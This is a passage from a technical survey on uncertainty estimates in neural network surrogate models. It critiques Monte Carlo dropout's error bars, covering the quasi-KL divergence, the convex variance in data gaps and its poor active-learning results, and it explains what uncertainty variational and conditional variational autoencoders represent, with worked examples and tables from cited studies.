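Learning the dropout rate makes the spread shrink with more data, but the error bar goes from 14 times too wide to about 160 times too narrow. Real networks have many more ways to adjust their weights and may not follow these numbers, but the example shows that a spread can shrink with more data and still be far from the right width.

A constant spread can also cause a program to keep making bad choices. Suppose one of two options gives a reward slightly more often, and the program repeatedly chooses between them by drawing one dropout prediction for each and picking the higher. If the dropout rate is fixed, there is always some chance that the masks remove the evidence for the better option. Osband and colleagues prove that the program therefore keeps choosing the worse option at a constant rate, however much data it collects.

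Results for larger networks are mixed. Osband and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units and found that its dropout distribution did not settle as they added data. *Sparsifying Bayesian neural networks with latent binary variables and normalizing flows* (2023) reports the same, at a given dropout rate, for a network that sorted points into five clusters. In contrast, *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) found that average epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew and was considerably higher on unfamiliar test images. *B-BACN* (2023), a study of cracks in images, found that the variance did not strictly fall towards zero with more data, and suggests that the expected decline is easier to reproduce on toy problems.

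Some of this irregular behaviour may not be specific to dropout, since *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) found the same main patterns with deep ensembles. With dropout, uncertainty fell as the training set grew on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but rose and fell on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On MNIST, it also fell when the network had more parameters, although a more flexible model should usually be less certain given the same data.

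### The size of the output

Verdoja and Kyrki point out that the formula also makes the spread proportional to the prediction. Suppose a network predicts drag by adding up 500 equal contributions, with a dropout rate of 0.1 in the last hidden layer. A prediction of 300 counts has a dropout standard deviation of 4.5 counts. If the engineer subtracts the average of 300 counts from all the training outputs before fitting, the prediction for a car 10 counts above average has a standard deviation of 0.15 counts. Subtracting a constant adds no information about drag, and with fixed hyperparameters it would not change a Gaussian process's error bars.

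Verdoja and Kyrki also found wider error bars where the function was larger, using a larger, non-linear network fitted to noise-free functions. They then trained a network on noisy data around a constant value of 0.5. When the last layer had an offset, training set the offset to 0.5 and the weights to zero, so the spread disappeared. Without the offset, the spread was constant, and it was larger at a dropout rate of 0.5 than at 0.2. They suggest limiting dropout to the inner layers if the outputs vary widely, because non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken the spread's dependence on output size.

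The dropout rate is therefore hard to treat as a neutral setting. In the formula, changing the rate from 0.2 to 0.5 doubles the error bar even if the data stay the same. Training can sometimes compensate, as it apparently did in the tanh networks of Gal and Ghahramani. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) still calls dependence on the rate the principal criticism of MC dropout, because the variance collapses if the rate is too low and the predictions get worse if it is too high. The networks in that study learn their dropout rates, but with a constant weight on the entropy term, as in the car surrogates described earlier.

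### An undefined divergence

Standard variational inference minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the approximation and the posterior, but for dropout that divergence does not exist in the usual sense. It requires the approximation to give zero probability to everything that the posterior gives zero probability. A dropout distribution puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, one for each mask. A Gaussian prior gives any finite set of points zero probability, and so does the posterior, because data cannot raise a prior probability of zero. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, conclude that standard variational inference with this approximation is impossible.

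Hron and colleagues show that the two repairs described earlier, very narrow Gaussians and a prior restricted to a grid of numbers, lead to the same place. As the Gaussians become narrower or the grid finer, the divergence goes to infinity. But it does so by an amount that is the same for every approximation of this type, so subtracting that amount leaves a finite limit:

$$\mathrm{QKL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_s q(s)\log\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}.$$

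The sum covers the points $s$ where $q$ has any probability. Here $q(s)$ is a probability and $p(s)$ is the target's density at that point. They call this the quasi-KL divergence. It is equal to

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_S) - \log Z_S, \qquad Z_S = \sum_s p(s),$$

where $p_S$ is the target restricted to those points and rescaled to add up to one. The first term favours probabilities in proportion to the target's density. The second favours placing the points where that density is high.

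The training software stays the same, because the gradients are identical to those of Gal and Ghahramani's objective, but the interpretation changes. The quasi-KL divergence can be negative, so a low value doesn't show that the approximation is close to the posterior. Maximising the corresponding objective also no longer maximises a lower bound on the log evidence. Hron and colleagues suggest that maximising it could therefore select prior settings that suit the approximation rather than the data, which may be why users have to choose those settings using validation data.

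Hron and colleagues illustrate their new objective, the quasi-KL divergence, by approximating a Gaussian in many dimensions with a distribution confined to fewer directions. As in principal component analysis, the best approximation keeps the directions with the largest variances and reproduces those variances exactly. For example, if two independent weights have variances 9 and 1 and the approximation is confined to a line, it keeps the variance of 9 and replaces the variance of 1 with 0. This result is sensible, but dropout has much less freedom than this approximation because its points cannot move independently. They leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a good posterior in general.

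### Where the masks put the probability

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, illustrate this lack of freedom with a problem whose exact posterior is known. Their model is a weighted sum of 10 bump-shaped functions with evenly spaced centres. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian, generated data with a noise standard deviation of 0.25, and gave each method the noise level. The exact posterior is a ten-dimensional Gaussian, which has a single peak.

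Dropout on 10 weights has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ masks, so its approximate posterior consists of 1,024 separate points. Each point keeps some of the 10 fitted weights and sets the others to zero. Training can adjust only the 10 weights, and changing one of them moves all 512 points that keep it. Le Folgoc and colleagues call the 1,024 possible functions an artefact of the design. Dropout would produce them however many peaks the true posterior had, so their number does not show that the data support many alternative explanations.

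None of the 1,024 points coincides with the true weights, so the true model has zero probability under dropout. The divergence of the dropout distribution from the exact posterior is infinite, compared with 3.19 for an approximation with an independent Gaussian per weight and 0.84 for the most flexible Gaussian tested. Dropout may work better in use than these figures suggest, because they don't measure whether the spread of the outputs is about right, which is what matters for a surrogate. A finite set of samples from the exact posterior would also have an infinite divergence, as would a deep ensemble of five networks, yet either could give good error bars.

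The spread from dropout may not measure what the model does not know, as an example with a single weight shows. Suppose the exact posterior for the weight is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation $s$. Dropout allows the weight only two values, zero and one other. The quasi-KL divergence is smallest when the other value is 1 and the dropout rate is $1/(1 + e^{1/(2s^2)})$.

| Posterior standard deviation | Learned dropout rate | Dropout standard deviation, learned rate | Dropout standard deviation, rate 0.1 |
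|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.30 |

At a fixed dropout rate, the spread does not depend on the posterior. With a learned rate, the spread depends on the posterior but is always too small. Its standard deviation is at most 67% of the correct one for any mean and $s$. When the posterior is narrow and far from zero, dropout must put almost all the probability on a single point, because the only other point available is zero, which the data rule out.

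In large networks, the separate points may blend into a smooth distribution, because the sum of many small random contributions is close to Gaussian. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of Monte Carlo Dropout in Wide Neural Networks*, prove that as untrained networks become wider, their outputs under dropout converge to a Gaussian process, even with the weights held fixed. They only sketch an argument that this might also hold after training, and they found correlated and non-Gaussian signals in networks of finite width. Even if it does hold, the smooth distribution may have the wrong width, because the masks still determine the variance.

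Le Folgoc and colleagues interpret the method differently, treating an on-off switch for each weight as part of the model. Dropout then finds a single best value for every weight and draws the switches from their prior, without updating them on the data. Under this interpretation, the spread at a fixed dropout rate mostly reflects an assumption that some units might be irrelevant.

### Error bars in a gap

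Suppose a training set contains two groups of cars with very different shapes and nothing in between. A useful error bar should be small near each group and larger between them. Foong and colleagues prove that MC dropout can't produce such error bars in a network with a single hidden ReLU layer if dropout is applied to the hidden units but not the inputs.

The proof is short. Write the network as

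$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \max(0, a_i(x)) + b,$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the weighted sum of the inputs that arrives at unit $i$. Dropout makes each output weight $w_i$ random and independent of the others, while $a_i(x)$ is not random. The variances therefore add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\, \max(0, a_i(x))^2.$$

The function $\max(0, a)^2$ is zero for negative $a$ and a parabola for positive $a$. It is convex, which means that between any two of its points it never rises above the straight line joining them. It stays convex when $a$ is a linear function of the inputs plus an offset, and so does a sum of such functions with positive coefficients. The whole variance is therefore convex in $x$, so on the straight line between two inputs it never exceeds the larger of its values at those inputs.

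So the error bars between the two groups of cars can be no wider than the widest error bars at the groups themselves. If they are small at both groups, they are small everywhere in the gap, and a different prior, dropout rate or optimiser cannot change this.

The proof allows the spread to grow outside the data. For example, a network with two hidden units, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and output weights of 1 computes $|x|$. With a dropout rate of 0.1 and rescaling of the units that are kept, the standard deviation of its output is $0.33|x|$. If the training data lie near −1 and 1, the standard deviation is about 0.33 at the data and 1.00 at $x = 3$, but zero at $x = 0$, in the middle of the gap. Beyond the data, the output of an active ReLU unit keeps growing linearly, and so does its contribution to the spread. The extrapolation plots of Gal and Ghahramani could therefore show widening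 error bars without being evidence that dropout detects gaps in the data. Their bounded spread for tanh is consistent with this explanation, because the output of a tanh unit levels off.

Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance, so convexity alone does not show that an approximation is wrong. Foong and colleagues therefore compared dropout with two references for the exact posterior of the same kind of network: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, and the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its width goes to infinity. On data in two clusters, the two references agreed closely and had much larger variances in the gap between the clusters than at the data. Dropout's variance was no larger in the gap than at the data. The missing uncertainty therefore came from the approximation, not from the model.

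Adding a second hidden layer removes the restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that such a network, at any dropout rate between 0 and 1, can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function as closely as desired on a bounded region. In their construction, one part of the network computes the mean, using so many copies of each unit that the random masks average out. Another part computes a value $v(x)$ and passes it to two final units with output weights 1 and −1. These units cancel on average, so they don't change the mean, but their independent masks add a variance of about $2r(1-r)v(x)^2$. A suitable choice of $v(x)$ can then produce any desired variance.

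The theorem covers the mean and variance at each input separately, not the correlations between inputs that a designer would need to compare two shapes. It also excludes dropout on the inputs, although the original Bayesian derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights. Foong and colleagues give a counterexample for networks of any depth that drop inputs, showing that if the mean predictions at two inputs are very different, the variance cannot be small at both.

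Ordinary training often fails to find the solutions that the theorem guarantees. Foong and colleagues compared dropout's standard deviation with that of the reference Gaussian process at 300 points along a line through the two clusters. Dropout's error bars were often about ten times too narrow between the clusters and somewhat too wide at the data. Deeper networks did no better. They also initialized networks to have the correct, wide error bars between the clusters, then trained them by variational inference as usual. The extra uncertainty disappeared, which suggests that the training objective is partly responsible.

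Depth has helped a related method more than it has helped dropout. In Farquhar (2022), *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, a network with an independent Gaussian for each weight has little extra uncertainty in a gap in the data when it has one layer and a significant amount when it has three, though still less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives. This is evidence that simple approximations can work in deep networks, but it doesn't involve dropout. Another possible repair is to give up independent masks, since the convexity proof depends on them. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports reasonable uncertainty between two clusters in a small regression test with structured dropout noise.

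### Choosing new data by dropout variance

Narrow error bars in gaps in the training data matter most when an engineer uses them to decide what to simulate next. Foong and colleagues tested this on a naval propulsion dataset with 11,934 examples and 14 inputs. Each method started with five random examples and added 50 more one at a time, always choosing the one with the largest predicted variance. The table gives the final test error, scaled so that always predicting zero would give an error near 1.

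| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen | Gaussian process, random | Dropout, chosen | Dropout, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The Gaussian processes are the infinitely wide versions of the networks in each row. Choosing examples by variance cut the Gaussian processes' error by about a factor of three. For dropout with one hidden layer, choosing by variance did three times worse than picking at random, and with more layers it made little difference.

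The convexity theorem explains only part of this failure. Dropout sometimes chose examples near the centre of the data, where a method with no uncertainty in gaps might be expected to choose none. Foong and colleagues found that its main fault was that its uncertainty did not fall in clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it kept choosing more examples from them. Osband and colleagues had warned about this behaviour.

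### A test with a known gap

Djupskås and colleagues looked for the same faults in a deliberately simple experiment. They generated data from

$$f(x) = \sin(4x) + c_0 + c_1 x + \left(c_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)x^2,$$

with random coefficients $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$. The inputs ran from −1.3 to 1.3, with no training data between −0.5 and 0.5. They used 15, 50 or 150 training points and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, using a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for the latter's weights.

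All three methods predicted the function more accurately with more data. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network had narrow error bars near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends. Dropout's error bars had nearly the same width everywhere, and raising the noise widened them by a similar amount in every region. Foong and colleagues' convexity theorem doesn't rule out wider error bars in the gap for a network with two hidden layers, so here too training did not find a solution that the network could represent.

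A two-dimensional version gave the same result. Djupskås and colleagues left a circular hole in the data where the target function oscillated rapidly. The Gaussian process's variance rose in the hole, but dropout's variance stayed constant even though its errors there were large. To get a similar fit near the data, they trained the Gaussian process on 500 examples and the network on 10,000.

Retraining the one-dimensional network from different random seeds changed its predictions considerably, but its error bars stayed flat. Across four seeds, the mean squared error ranged from 0.14 to 0.33. The networks' predictions differed most where there was no training data, so pooling them produced error bars much more like those of the Bayesian methods. By the law of total variance, the pooled variance is the average dropout variance plus the variance between the networks' means. If each network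 has a dropout standard deviation of 0.2, and the standard deviation between their means is 0.05 at the data and 0.5 in the gap, the pooled standard deviations are 0.21 and 0.54.

Nearly all of the useful variation in that example comes from the seeds, and each seed takes another training run. When Djupskås and colleagues turned dropout off during training and used it only for prediction, the match with the Bayesian methods was even closer. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) provides some evidence that seeds matter. On CIFAR-10, resampling the training set produced only about 11% as much epistemic uncertainty as changing the seed. CIFAR-10 is an image classification task, and the balance may differ in a small regression problem.

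The experiment is too small to show how dropout behaves in a large surrogate. It tested one fixed dropout rate and used the same weight decay for 15 points as for 150, although the Bayesian derivation calls for a weight decay ten times smaller with 150 points. Osband and colleagues' objection applies most directly under these conditions. The Bayesian network used tanh units instead of ReLU, so its error bars may differ partly because the model differs. The paper compares the error bars mainly by their shape in plots and does not report coverage. Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before anyone can fully reject the method.

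## What kind of uncertainty does a variational autoencoder represent?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) mainly represents variation among outputs, not uncertainty about the network that produces them. Monte Carlo dropout gets different predictions by changing the network on each pass, whereas a VAE keeps the network fixed and gets different outputs by feeding it new random numbers. The spread of the VAE's outputs estimates how much the data vary, which is mostly aleatoric uncertainty.

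### Generating outputs from hidden variables

Two groups developed the method independently: Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, and Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*. Both assume that an unobserved latent variable $z$ lies behind each observed output $y$. In the simplest version, the model generates an output by drawing $z$ from a prior and then drawing $y$ from a distribution that depends on $z$:

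$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(y \mid z).$$

Under the prior, the components of $z$ are independent standard Gaussians. A neural network with weights $\theta$, called the decoder, turns $z$ into the parameters of the distribution for $y$, such as a mean and a variance for each pixel of an image. Usually $z$ has far fewer components than $y$. For the pressures on a car's surface, a few dozen latent variables might capture the main differences between pressure fields, and the decoder would turn them into a million pressures.

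Training also requires inferring which values of $z$ could have produced an observed $y$. Bayes' rule expresses this as a posterior, $p_\theta(z \mid y)$, which cannot be computed exactly when the decoder is a neural network. A second network, the encoder, therefore approximates it. The encoder takes $y$ and returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each component of $z$. These define a Gaussian approximate posterior, $q_\phi(z \mid y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the encoder's weights.

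A variational autoencoder uses the same encoder for every example, so finding the approximate posterior for a new output takes one forward pass instead of a new optimisation. This is called amortised inference. The encoder must also work for outputs outside the training set, and Rezende and colleagues found that it did so only if they added noise to it during training.

### The objective for one example

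Training adjusts both networks together to maximise the ELBO. For a single example it is

$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid y)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid y) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

The expected log-likelihood is high if values of $z$ drawn from the encoder's distribution decode to something close to $y$. The divergence penalises the encoder for departing from the prior. With the Gaussians above, it has an exact formula:

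$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big).$$

It is zero if the encoder returns a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every component, whatever $y$ is. In that case $z$ contains no information about the output.

The software estimates the expected log-likelihood by drawing values of $z$. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per example was enough if each training step used a batch of about 100 examples. But training follows derivatives, and a random draw from a distribution with mean $\mu$ has no obvious derivative with respect to $\mu$. Their solution, the reparameterisation trick, moves the randomness into a separate variable:

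$$z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

For a given $\varepsilon$, a small change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ causes a small, predictable change in $z$, so derivatives can pass from the decoder through $z$ to the encoder.

An older estimator multiplies the quantity of interest by the derivative of the log density. It doesn't need the reparameterisation trick, but it is much noisier. For example, the expected value of $z^2$ has derivative $2\mu$ with respect to $\mu$. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, both estimators give 2 on average, but the variance of a single draw is 0.04 with the reparameterisation trick and 114 with the older estimator.

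### A linear example

The simplest VAE has a single latent variable and a linear decoder. Suppose that

$$y = 2z + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Rezende and colleagues point out that a linear model with one layer of latent variables is factor analysis, a much older statistical method. Its posterior is exactly Gaussian, with

$$\mathbb{E}(z \mid y) = \frac{2y}{1 + 2^2} = 0.4y, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(z \mid y) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^2} = 0.2.$$

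For an observed output of 5, the posterior mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.45. The next table compares an encoder that returns this posterior with one that returns a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Encoder's distribution for z | Expected log-likelihood | Divergence from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.45 | −1.82 | 2.40 | −4.22 |
| Mean 2.5, standard deviation 0.1 | −0.94 | 4.93 | −5.87 |

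The narrow distribution reproduces the output better, since twice 2.5 is exactly 5, but its larger divergence outweighs the gain. The exact posterior gives an ELBO of −4.22, which equals the log probability density of the output under the model, so no encoder could give a higher ELBO.

A plain autoencoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder returns a single code instead of a distribution, and training minimises only the reconstruction error. With the decoder above, the code would be 2.5. A plain autoencoder gives no error bar for the code and no rule for drawing new codes, and a code chosen at random may decode to something unlike any real output. In a VAE, the divergence keeps the encoder's distributions close to the prior, so values drawn from the prior are more likely to decode to plausible outputs. The two models are closely related. Kingma and Welling cite a result that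 principal component analysis, which is equivalent to a linear autoencoder, is the maximum-likelihood fit of a linear model like the one above as the noise shrinks to zero.

### Doubt about z and doubt about the weights

"Variational posterior" means different things for a VAE and for a Bayesian neural network, although both come from maximising an ELBO.

| | Variational autoencoder | Bayesian neural network |
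|---|---|---|
| Unknown quantity | The latent variable behind one example | The weights of the network |
| Number of posteriors | One for each example | One for the whole training set |
| What narrows the posterior | More measurements of the same example | More training examples |
| Weights after training | One fitted value each | A distribution |

Kingma and Welling explicitly use maximum likelihood, or the most probable value under a prior, for the weights, and variational inference only for the latent variables. Rezende and colleagues put a Gaussian prior on the decoder's weights, but in their objective it becomes weight decay, and training still produces one value per weight. In an appendix to *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling derive a version with a posterior over the weights as well, but they leave experiments with it to future work.

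In the linear example, suppose training has to learn the factor of 2. If the noise variance is known, the standard error of the learned factor is about 0.56 with ten examples and about 0.0006 with ten million. If both fits give 2, the VAE computes a variance of 0.2 for $z$ in both cases. With ten examples, however, the true factor could easily be 1.44 or 2.56, one standard error away, and the correct variance would then be 0.33 or 0.13.

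More measurements of the same example would narrow the posterior for $z$. If one value of $z$ produced ten outputs with independent noise, the posterior variance would fall to $1/(1 + 10 \times 4) = 0.024$. The encoder's uncertainty is therefore epistemic in one sense, because further measurements could reduce it. But $z$ is the hidden cause of one example, and knowing it more precisely gives little evidence about whether the decoder is right.

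To predict new outputs, users draw $z$ from the prior instead. For fixed weights, the variance of the output is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid z, \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_z\big[\mathbb{E}(y \mid z, \theta)\big].$$

In the linear example, the variance is 1 + 4 = 5, where the 1 comes from the decoder's noise and the 4 from the variation in $z$. In the decomposition that Nemani and colleagues use, all of this variance is aleatoric, and the epistemic part is zero because training keeps only one set of weights. Users also lose some of the aleatoric part if they decode each $z$ to a mean and do not add the decoder's noise. In the example, the variance is then 4 instead of 5, so a nominal 95% interval contains 92% of new outputs.

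*Uncertainty-aware damage identification in short-span bridges via physics-informed variational autoencoder* (2026) measured the effect of leaving out the decoder's own error. The encoder estimates the damage to a bridge, and an exact numerical solver replaces the decoder. The study compared this version with one that used a neural network decoder, trained on simulations and then frozen. With 14,000 simulations, the two versions performed about equally well. With 500, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true values 88.2% of the time with the exact solver and 83.4% with the network. The network's errors shifted the estimates, but the intervals had almost the same average width in both versions because the likelihood did not include those errors. Coverage was below 95% even with the exact solver, so the decoder's error explains only part of the overconfidence.

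A model can have a posterior over its decoder's weights, but this takes extra computation. *Variational Graph Neural Networks for Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems* (2026) does this for a network that is not a VAE. It keeps the early layers fixed and learns distributions only for the decoder's weights, because learning them for all the weights would take much more computation and make training harder.

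Archbold, Kazlauskaite and Cirak (2024), in *Variational Bayesian surrogate modelling with application to robust design optimisation*, combine latent variables with uncertainty about the function itself. Their surrogate is for products whose dimensions vary in manufacturing. It treats the inputs as random, compresses them into a few latent variables and puts a Gaussian process prior on the function from those variables to the output. The resulting distribution includes both manufacturing variation and uncertainty about the function, but with unlimited data only the manufacturing variation would remain.

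### Making predictions for a given input

A VAE trained only on outputs can generate a plausible pressure field, but it can't predict the field for a particular car. The conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) adds the input $x$ to each part of the model. Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, train one by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x, y)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x, y) \,\|\, p_\theta(z \mid x)\big),$$

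which is a lower bound on $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The prior can now depend on the input, in which case a third network computes it. To make a prediction, the user draws several values of $z$ from this prior and decodes each one together with $x$. The encoder plays no part, because it needs the output that the user is trying to predict.

This creates a mismatch between training and prediction. During training, $z$ comes from an encoder that receives the correct answer as an input, so the decoder's task is easier than it is during prediction. The divergence reduces the mismatch by pulling the encoder and the prior together. Sohn and colleagues found that giving the divergence more weight was ineffective. They also trained a variant without an encoder, which draws $z$ from the prior network in both training and prediction.

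They tested both on handwritten digits, giving each model one, two or three quarters of an image and having it predict the rest. With one quarter given, the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 63.9 for the CVAE and 99.8 for an ordinary network. With three quarters given, it was 21.0 and 26.0. The gap per missing pixel also shrank, as expected when fewer completions are possible. The ordinary network produced a single blurred completion, while the CVAE's samples were sharper and could complete the same fragment as a 3 or a 5.

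The variant without an encoder also scored 99.8 with one quarter given, no better than the ordinary network, so putting random numbers into a network is not enough to make it learn a useful distribution. But in a test on outlining birds in photographs, this variant was the most accurate of the models Sohn and colleagues proposed, which suggests that the best model for a single answer may not be the best for a range of answers.

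Like an ordinary VAE, a CVAE has only one set of weights, so its error bars leave out uncertainty about those weights. Suppose that $y = bx + 2z + \text{noise}$, where the noise variance is again 1, and the model has to learn the slope $b$ from ten training examples, five at $x = -1$ and five at $x = 1$. If it estimates the slope by least squares and gets everything else exactly right, the variance of the prediction error is $5 + 0.5x^2$, but the CVAE gives a variance of 5 at every $x$.

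| Input x | CVAE standard deviation | Actual standard deviation of the error | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.35 | 94% |
| 3 | 2.24 | 3.08 | 84% |
| 10 | 2.24 | 7.42 | 45% |

With ten million examples at the same two inputs, coverage would be 95% in every row, even though the CVAE's standard deviation would be the same. The omission matters most when there are few examples and at inputs far from those examples.

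### Simulators with random outputs

CVAEs are well suited to stochastic simulators. Suppose that, for one input, a simulator returns 10 half the time and 20 the other half. A network that predicts a single Gaussian would give a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5, which makes 15 the most likely result even though it never occurs. A CVAE can decode negative values of $z$ to 10 and positive values to 20. *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) classifies CVAEs as models of the form $Y = g(X, \xi)$, where the random input $\xi$ can represent the simulator's randomness.

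*AI Emulation of Stochastic Sudden Stratospheric Warming with Interpretable Latent Structure* (Boscu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) used a CVAE to imitate a simplified simulator of the polar vortex, the winds that circle the pole high in the winter atmosphere. The simulator has 75 variables and two long-lived regimes, one with strong winds and one with weak. Small random disturbances occasionally push it from one to the other. A deterministic surrogate would tend to stay in whichever regime it started in.

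The CVAE takes the state on one day and generates a possible state for the next, using 32 latent variables. Its encoder receives only the current state, so users can also draw $z$ from it when they make predictions, which avoids the mismatch that Sohn and colleagues described. The decoder receives $z$ and the part of the current state that describes atmospheric waves, but not the winds, so $z$ must carry information about the current winds as well as randomness. The main direction of variation in $z$ has a correlation of 0.98 with wind speed at 30 km altitude.

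Boscu and colleagues trained the model on 250,000 simulated days, which included 388 collapses of the vortex. A second model, trained on a tenth of the data with only 33 collapses, did equally well on the long-term statistics. All of the training data came from one long simulation.

To test one-day predictions, they generated 500 samples from each of 200 starting states in each regime. The error in wind speed was close to the minimum that the simulator's randomness allows in the weak regime, and about twice the minimum at most altitudes in the strong regime. Over long periods, the CVAE reproduced the typical duration of each regime and the probability that a weakened vortex would collapse before recovering. Its distribution of winds in the strong regime was slightly too narrow, with a slightly high mean. These results show that a CVAE can learn a complicated output distribution, but they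 don't measure the coverage of intervals for individual forecasts.

### Deterministic simulators with few runs

A perfect CVAE of a deterministic simulator would have no spread. An engineer with few simulator runs still needs an error bar, because many functions fit those runs and disagree elsewhere. The definition of a probabilistic surrogate in *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) requires the surrogate's distribution to represent this uncertainty about the deterministic function and keep it separate from observation noise.

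In the earlier example with two noise-free runs at inputs 0 and 2, the Gaussian process had a standard deviation of about 0.60 at input 1. A flexible CVAE trained on the same runs can reproduce both outputs with almost no spread. No term in its objective widens the spread at 1, where there is no training example, so its error bar there depends on how the networks happen to interpolate.

In practice, conditional generative models often show some spread even when the target is deterministic. *Generative Neural Operators through Diffusion Last Layer* (2026) attributes this spread in diffusion models, which generate outputs by gradually removing noise, to limited data, approximation error or unfinished training. It describes the spread as a heuristic sign of epistemic uncertainty that is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

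Sharma, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found a more regular pattern in *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance*. Flow models learn to move random noise step by step towards plausible outputs. When the network had not yet learned the fine detail of a function, its samples for one input resembled the true outputs at neighbouring inputs. The extra variance roughly matched or exceeded the squared error of the mean, and the resulting intervals had coverage close to nominal. This variance shrank with more training or data, but it was indistinguishable from real noise in the samples alone.

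That result may not carry over to VAEs, which Sharma and colleagues did not test. None of the four other methods they compared, including Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, showed the same pattern. A VAE's decoder noise can account for some of its errors on the training data, but the noise does not indicate how large the errors are at inputs where the VAE has no data.

Ben Azizi, Guilloteau and colleagues (2026), in *A Variational Latent-Space Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Spectral Image Emulation*, measured the coverage of VAE surrogates for PROSAIL, a deterministic simulator of the light that vegetation reflects. They trained a VAE on the simulated images, then discarded the encoder and trained a mapper network to turn the simulator's inputs into a distribution over $z$. The resulting model is conditional but differs from the CVAE of Sohn and colleagues. One version predicts each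 pixel separately, and the other uses convolutional layers to predict a whole image.

The data set contained 10,915 simulated images, each with 64 × 64 pixels and 211 wavelength bands, and 70% of them were used for training. Ben Azizi and colleagues also trained versions on satellite images of the ocean. For each test input they made 50 forward passes and built a Gaussian interval from the mean and standard deviation of the results. They tried random draws of $z$, dropout in the decoder, and both together. The table gives the coverage of nominal 90% intervals.

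| Test images | Version | Random z only | Dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vegetation | Pixel by pixel | 83.3% | 97.3% | 99.2% |
| Simulated vegetation | Convolutional | 44.7% | 89.7% | 92.6% |
| Satellite | Pixel by pixel | 22.6% | 28.8% | 48.6% |
| Satellite | Convolutional | 38.7% | 67.1% | 69.9% |

Coverage was too low in all four cases when only $z$ was drawn at random. On the simulated images, the convolutional version's intervals missed more than half of the true values. The satellite test was harder because it included land and cloud pixels for which the model had no valid inputs.

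These figures fit the argument that the spread from $z$ leaves out error in the decoder, but they don't isolate that error. The intervals also leave out the decoder's noise, because they use only the spread of its outputs. Training also gave the divergence term a weight of at most 0.001, which probably narrowed the distributions over $z$. The convolutional version with dropout had good average coverage, but this doesn't prove that dropout measures epistemic uncertainty.

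PROSAIL also needs little compute. At 5.58 seconds per image, simulating the whole data set would take about 17 hours. The same number of car simulations, at 61,000 core-hours each, would take about 670 million core-hours, so a car surrogate has to learn from far fewer runs. Uncertainty about its decoder is therefore likely to matter more.

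## When is a variational autoencoder's uncertainty wrong?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) can give wrong error bars even with plenty of training data. Training relies on an approximate encoder and an assumed level of decoder noise, and a poor choice of either can change the spread of the outputs. Some engineers also use a VAE's probability density to detect unusual inputs, which can fail badly too.

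### Errors in the encoder

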